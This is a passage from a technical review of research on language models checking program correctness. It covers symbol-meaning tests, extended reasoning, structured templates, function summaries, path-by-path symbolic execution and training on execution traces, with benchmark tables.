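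Asking for a short answer doesn't solve the problem, because open-source models still did especially badly with altered operators, and accuracy fell as programs became more complex. Short answers also make raw accuracy easy to misread. Five out of every six programs are faulty, so a model that always reported an error would get 83% of the verdicts right, although it would still have to name the correct rule.

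Both studies isolate the effect of unfamiliar meanings better than the work on length or nesting does. No real language swaps plus and minus, but smaller differences in what a symbol means are common. A Python class can define its own meaning for `<`, and in Structured Text, a language for industrial controllers, `=` compares two values while `:=` assigns one. A model trained heavily on Python could misread such code by applying the usual Python meanings, but it has probably seen enough of both languages to do much better than it would with an invented one.

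### Strength of the evidence by feature

For each feature, the table lists the newest model tested in the evidence. All of these models are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

| Feature | Effect | Strength of evidence | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting numeric thresholds | Models counted 3 to 60 scenarios where the key has 117 | Weak, because the question doesn't define a scenario | GPT-5.2 |
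| Length | Claude Opus 4.7 found 92.0% of violations overall and 77.7% at 101–200 lines | Correlation, and the two main studies disagree on which errors increase | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Pointers and linked data | Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 44% of safe programs with linked data | Correlation, with no separate test of aliasing | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Several threads | GPT-5 failed on 15% of termination tasks, but Claude Opus 4.7 found 96.5% of data races | Correlation, and the effect depends on the question | Claude Opus 4.7 |
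| Large, deeply nested programs | GPT-5-mini fell from 94% to 57% with a similar number of executed steps | Correlation, with number of steps roughly equal | GPT-5-mini |
| Code outside the prompt | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flagged 46.7% of flaws from excerpts and 91.9% with the repository | Fairly strong, since the functions were the same, but reasoning settings differed | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Meaningless names | No loss of accuracy | Controlled, but on a separate set of problems | Reasoning models from 2025 |
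| Familiar symbols with new meanings | GPT-5-mini fell from 99% to 79%, and o3-mini from 100% to 41% | Controlled, but more extreme than real languages | GPT-5-mini |

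## Raising accuracy without a formal tool

Models often miss a fault because their analysis leaves out the input that triggers it, especially when the program is long or the relevant code is in another function. Researchers have tried letting models reason at greater length, prescribing the steps of the analysis, splitting programs into smaller pieces and training models on records of what programs do. All of these methods still rely on the model's judgment, so none can guarantee a correct answer.

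### More reasoning before the answer

The clearest test of extended reasoning is the earlier comparison of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off and on, because Bayer and colleagues kept the model, programs and prompt the same. The table shows the gain for each property.

| Property | Violations found, reasoning off | Violations found, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 39.0% | 69.0% |
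| Overflow | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Termination | 88.5% | 95.5% |
| Reachability | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Data races | 49.5% | 74.5% |
| All five | 56.9% | 77.8% |

The model's accuracy on safe programs hardly changed, so it did not simply become more likely to report faults. This result is better evidence than the earlier comparison of DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, because those are different models.

The smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with reasoning on. The share of violations it found fell from 49.4% to 48.0%, and its accuracy on safe programs fell from 90.7% to 85.4%. This was partly because the model often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer before giving a verdict, and unfinished answers counted as wrong.

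Reasoning made an even larger difference in *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025), which tested models on 230 short Python programs, half of which can run forever. To get credit for "runs forever", a model had to name an input on which the program was still running after five seconds. Always answering "terminates" would have scored 50%. Meta's model, CWM, was right 37% of the time when it answered directly, 55% when prompted to reason step by step, and 94% in its full reasoning mode. Qwen3-32B scored 49%, 68% and 94% in the same three conditions. The team warns that success on such small programs may not carry over to large codebases.

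However, *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that on formal-language tasks, longer reasoning times mostly went with lower success rates. The paper attributes this to models getting stuck in repetitive loops. Harder tasks also take longer, so the correlation doesn't show that a model would do better if it stopped earlier.

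### Prescribing the steps

A model can reason at length and still skip the case that matters. Ugare and Chandra tried to prevent this with *semi-formal reasoning*, in which an agent must fill in a template with evidence from the code. To decide whether two patches are equivalent, it has to do the following:

1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. Trace the code for each test and state whether the test passes with each patch.
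3. If the patches differ, name a test that shows the difference.
4. Derive the verdict from the definition of equivalence, which is that every test has the same result with both patches.

A similar template for the heater could require the model to list every line that assigns `mode`, the condition for reaching that line, and any later line that overwrites the value. A model that filled it in correctly would find the override.

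Ugare and Chandra tested the template with Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches they had chosen for their difficulty. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%. Their percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not, which makes it possible to count each kind of error.

| | Ordinary prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs judged different | 22 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Different pairs judged equivalent | 15 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
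| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The model missed only three fewer real differences, although it took almost three times as many steps. Someone looking for unsafe states would care more about missed differences than false alarms.

The template also helped on the 200 AI-written patches described earlier. Among agents that could browse the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 87.0% to 93.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 84.5% to 91.5%, while taking about twice as many steps. A simple baseline, comparing the text of the two patches for similarity, was right 73% of the time, even with a cut-off chosen on the same 200 patches. The agents could read the tests that determined the correct answer, so the 93% doesn't show how well they would do on code without tests.

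In the remaining errors, Claude Opus 4.5 assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, guessed a library function's behaviour from its name, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it. The template requires evidence, but no program checks whether it is true.

The results on other tasks were mixed. In one, the agent received a failing Java test and had to locate the bug. With the template, Claude Opus 4.5 completely located 47.8% of 90 bugs within five guesses, up from 43.3%, a gain of four bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. The agents had trouble when the test did not call the faulty class directly. For example, one test calls a parser for data files, but the bug is in the class that configures the parser.

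On 15 questions about how code behaves, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's (84.2% to 84.8%). Ugare and Chandra suggest the benefit may level off once a model is strong at a task. That doesn't explain the Java result, where Sonnet started well below Opus and still gained nothing.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, found a few more flaws with Liu and Böhme's step-by-step prompt than with a general one. But a properly completed form can still contain bad reasoning. Hu and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Five of the six produced well-formed records at least 97% of the time, yet many of the records contained errors.

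The structure did make those errors easier to detect. In cases where fixed rules found an error in the record, a language model judging free-text reasoning reported no error 86.8% of the time. However, some of the free-text explanations may not have contained the same error.

### Summarising functions before checking their callers

Sometimes a model can't reach the right verdict from one function, however carefully it reasons. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each of 138 vulnerable functions contained enough information to recognise its flaw, and judged that 99 did not. In 60% of those 99 cases, the missing evidence was inside a function that the vulnerable one calls, and in 19% it was in the checks made by callers. These figures rest on the model's judgement, although it had a description of each flaw.

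Adding the surrounding code to the prompt seems like the obvious remedy, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that doing so naively doesn't solve the problem. NLForge, the system by Li and Song, gives the model short summaries of the called functions instead:

1. Ordinary software parses the program and works out which functions call which.
2. Starting with functions that call no others, the model summarises what memory each one allocates, frees and initialises, and what its callers must guarantee.
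3. When the model reaches a caller, NLForge inserts the summaries as comments around each call, with requirements before it and effects after it.
4. The model checks whether the caller meets the requirements and passes any that remain up to the next caller.

If functions call each other in a circle, NLForge repeats the process until the summaries stop changing or it reaches a limit.

Suppose a function `fill(buf, n)` writes n bytes into a buffer. Its summary would include the requirement that the buffer have room for n bytes. A caller that supplies a 64-byte buffer and sets n to 100 breaks this requirement. A caller that only forwards a buffer and size it received isn't necessarily wrong, so the requirement becomes part of that caller's summary too.

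Li and Song compared this method with giving the same model the whole program. The control-flow programs in the table have complicated branches, and many come from real software such as Windows drivers and the OpenSSL encryption library.

| Model | Programs | Missed violations, whole program | Missed violations, summaries | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
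| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Control flow | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Control flow | 44 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Control flow | 35 | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Data structures | 13 | 6 | 110 | 206 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Data structures | 130 | 57 | 42 | 139 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Data structures | 26 | 65 | 176 | 177 |

The best result came from Qwen3.5-27B on control flow, where it found about 90% of the violations with summaries and 48% without them, without raising more false alarms. On data structures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B missed fewer violations with summaries but raised far more false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite missed more than twice as many violations. A short summary can easily omit how the elements of a list are connected, and the model then can't tell whether a caller is safe. Li and Song warn that errors in summaries can spread from one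 function to the next.

With summaries, missed violations across the three models fell from 301 to 216, a total that also includes simple synthetic tests. Qwen3.5-27B missed 121 fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite missed 48 more. Total errors, including false alarms, rose from 285 to 313 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 324 to 374 for Qwen3.5-27B, but fell from 555 to 477 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Summaries are therefore most useful when missing a violation is much worse than raising a false alarm.

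The method also takes more computation, because the model must make separate passes over each function for allocation, freeing, initialisation and other aspects, whereas the whole-program method uses only one prompt. Li and Song suggest storing the summaries so that after a later change, only the functions it affects have to be rechecked.

The comparison also covers only memory errors and integer overflow. For decision code, a summary would have to record facts such as "this function sets the mode to HEAT if manual is on and fault is off". Li and Song did not test such summaries.

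### Reading one path at a time

A model can also overlook a case within a single function, as with the heater's override. *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) presents AutoExe, which splits a program into paths and asks a model about each one. Unlike traditional symbolic execution, AutoExe keeps each path as source code and uses the language model instead of a constraint solver.

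Ordinary program analysis does all the work before the model's judgement. AutoExe parses the code, draws a graph of the possible steps, groups paths that cover the same lines, and removes lines that can't affect the property. It keeps loops as loops instead of unrolling them, so the number of groups is always finite. For the heater, one of the resulting pieces would look roughly like this:

```
def decide(temp, manual, fault):
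    assume temp >= 60
    assume not (60 < temp < 80)
    assume temp > 80
    mode = "OFF"
    assume manual and not fault
    mode = "HEAT"
```

Each `assume` line states a condition that holds on this path. The model then has to decide whether the heater never returns HEAT above 80. The violation is easy to see here because only the lines on the path remain.

The heater has four independent `if` statements, which give 16 combinations. Eight are impossible, such as those that require a temperature both below 60 and above 80. Without a solver to discard these, the model has to notice the contradictions itself, and models did this badly in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. Twenty independent `if` statements could produce over a million pieces, each needing its own prompt.

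AutoExe improved the accuracy of most of the seven open-weight models in the main test. On 85 short Python programs, average accuracy rose from 86.4% to 91.1%. On 31 programs with hand-written properties, it rose from 65.9% to 72.4%, or about two programs per model. Llama 3.1 8B got five more of these right with AutoExe, but Gemma 3 27B got three fewer.

Another test used five known bugs in applications for the X11 window system. Two small models found none of the bugs when given the relevant source files, one when given only the relevant functions, and three when given AutoExe's pieces. But the researchers derived each property from a known crash and used that knowledge to identify the right piece. The test therefore shows that small models can recognise a bug more easily in a short extract, but not that they could find it among the other pieces.

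Even a short piece of code can mislead a model. In one of the paper's examples, a program rounds a number to the nearest integer, and the property to check is that the result is never further from zero than the input. GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted the whole program. When given only the branch for numbers ending in .5, it correctly reported a violation, since 2.5 becomes 3, but it wrongly accepted the branch for other numbers.

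Li and colleagues call that last answer correct, but the branch turns 1.7 into 2, which also breaks the property. The verdict on the whole program was still right because another piece had failed. If someone had repaired only the .5 branch, the model could have made the same mistake and called a faulty program safe.

### Training on records of execution

The methods so far change what a model receives or how it answers. Bayer and colleagues instead changed the model itself, training Qwen3-8B on traces from Soteria, a symbolic execution tool. They ran Soteria on about a million C files from GitHub, got about 34,000 usable traces, and selected the 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that a fault occurs on every feasible input. Training the model to predict the text of these traces took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors.

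The table compares the trained model with the original and with two control versions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Violations found | Safe programs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| Original | On | 48.0% | 85.4% |
| Trained on 3,208 bug traces | Off | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Trained on 3,208 bug traces | On | 67.3% | 78.0% |
| Trained on the same C files without traces | Off | 40.2% | 87.4% |
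| Trained on all 34,495 traces | Off | 39.9% | 83.8% |

With reasoning off, training on the bug traces mainly made the model more likely to report a fault. The share of violations it found rose by 7.3 percentage points, but the share of safe programs it recognised fell by 10.7 points. Training helped when the model could also reason, although reasoning had not helped the original model.

The drop from 90.7% to 78.0% on safe programs comes mostly from unfinished answers. The trained model with reasoning on gave no usable verdict on 13.4% of the programs, compared with 1.6% for the original with reasoning off. Among finished answers, the trained model found 77.1% of the violations and recognised 90.8% of the safe programs, compared with 50.8% and 91.2% for the original. This comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because it ran out of tokens more often on long programs, where violations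 are harder to find. Allowing three times as many tokens raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points.

In a control version, training on the same files without traces reduced the share of violations the model found, so the model did not just need to see more C code. Training on all the traces, including those without a fault, also reduced the share. Putting two example traces in the prompt instead of training on them lowered it to 41.1%.

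However, the method seems fragile. Soteria's traces are web pages. When Bayer and colleagues converted them to plain text before training, the model with reasoning turned on found only 33.2% of the violations and left 45% of its answers unfinished.

The share of violations found rose most for overflow (37.5% to 66.0%) and memory safety (19.0% to 47.0%). For reachability, the property closest to the faults in decision code, it rose only from 54.5% to 60.0%, which could be due to chance. The larger Qwen3-32B found more violations overall with reasoning on and no special training. Bayer and colleagues did not test whether the traces would help it too.

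Meta trained CWM on records of ordinary executions, including more than 120 million traced Python functions. Each record gives the values of the local variables as the program runs. For the heater at 81 degrees, with manual on and fault off, the record would show `mode` changing from HOLD to OFF to HEAT.

Meta's team measured the effect by training smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions of the model with and without the traces. The traces raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. Accuracy at finding an input that produces a given output rose much less, from 45.8% to 51.5%. Finding a counterexample is closer to the second task, because the forbidden result is known and the model has to find an input that leads to it.

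CWM can write a predicted trace instead of reasoning in words. On the same output-prediction test, the full-size model was right 87.7% of the time with traces and 94.3% with ordinary reasoning, but the traces used less than half as many tokens (an average of 497, compared with 1,164). In Meta's termination test, CWM did no better than Qwen3-32B when both could reason. CWM scored much higher than Qwen3-32B in the study by Sultan and colleagues when each model gave one answer, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the traces.

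### Where source-only reading ends

Extended reasoning, structured prompts and voting across several answers need only the source text, although Ugare and Chandra's agents could also run small scripts. NLForge uses a parser only to organise the program, so its verdicts still come from a model reading the code.

AutoExe is a borderline case. To remove a line, its software has to determine that the line can't affect the property on any execution, which is the kind of fact a formal tool derives. If the software removes a line that matters, the model analyzes the code without it.

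The trained models work from source text alone, but training them required other software. Bayer and colleagues needed a symbolic execution tool, and Meta had to run the programs.

A method is no longer source-only once a formal tool decides the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* gives an example from the Linux kernel. A function reads a count supplied by the user and copies that many pairs of values into two arrays. Whether this is safe depends on how the limit on the count compares with the size of the arrays, both of which the code defines as named constants. In BugLens, a language model reviews warnings about code like this. It could have looked up both constants, but it did not do so and classified the warning as a bug. In the paper's own system, EVIDENT, a language model identifies the information needed for the check, but a program analyser, Eva, decides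 the verdict.
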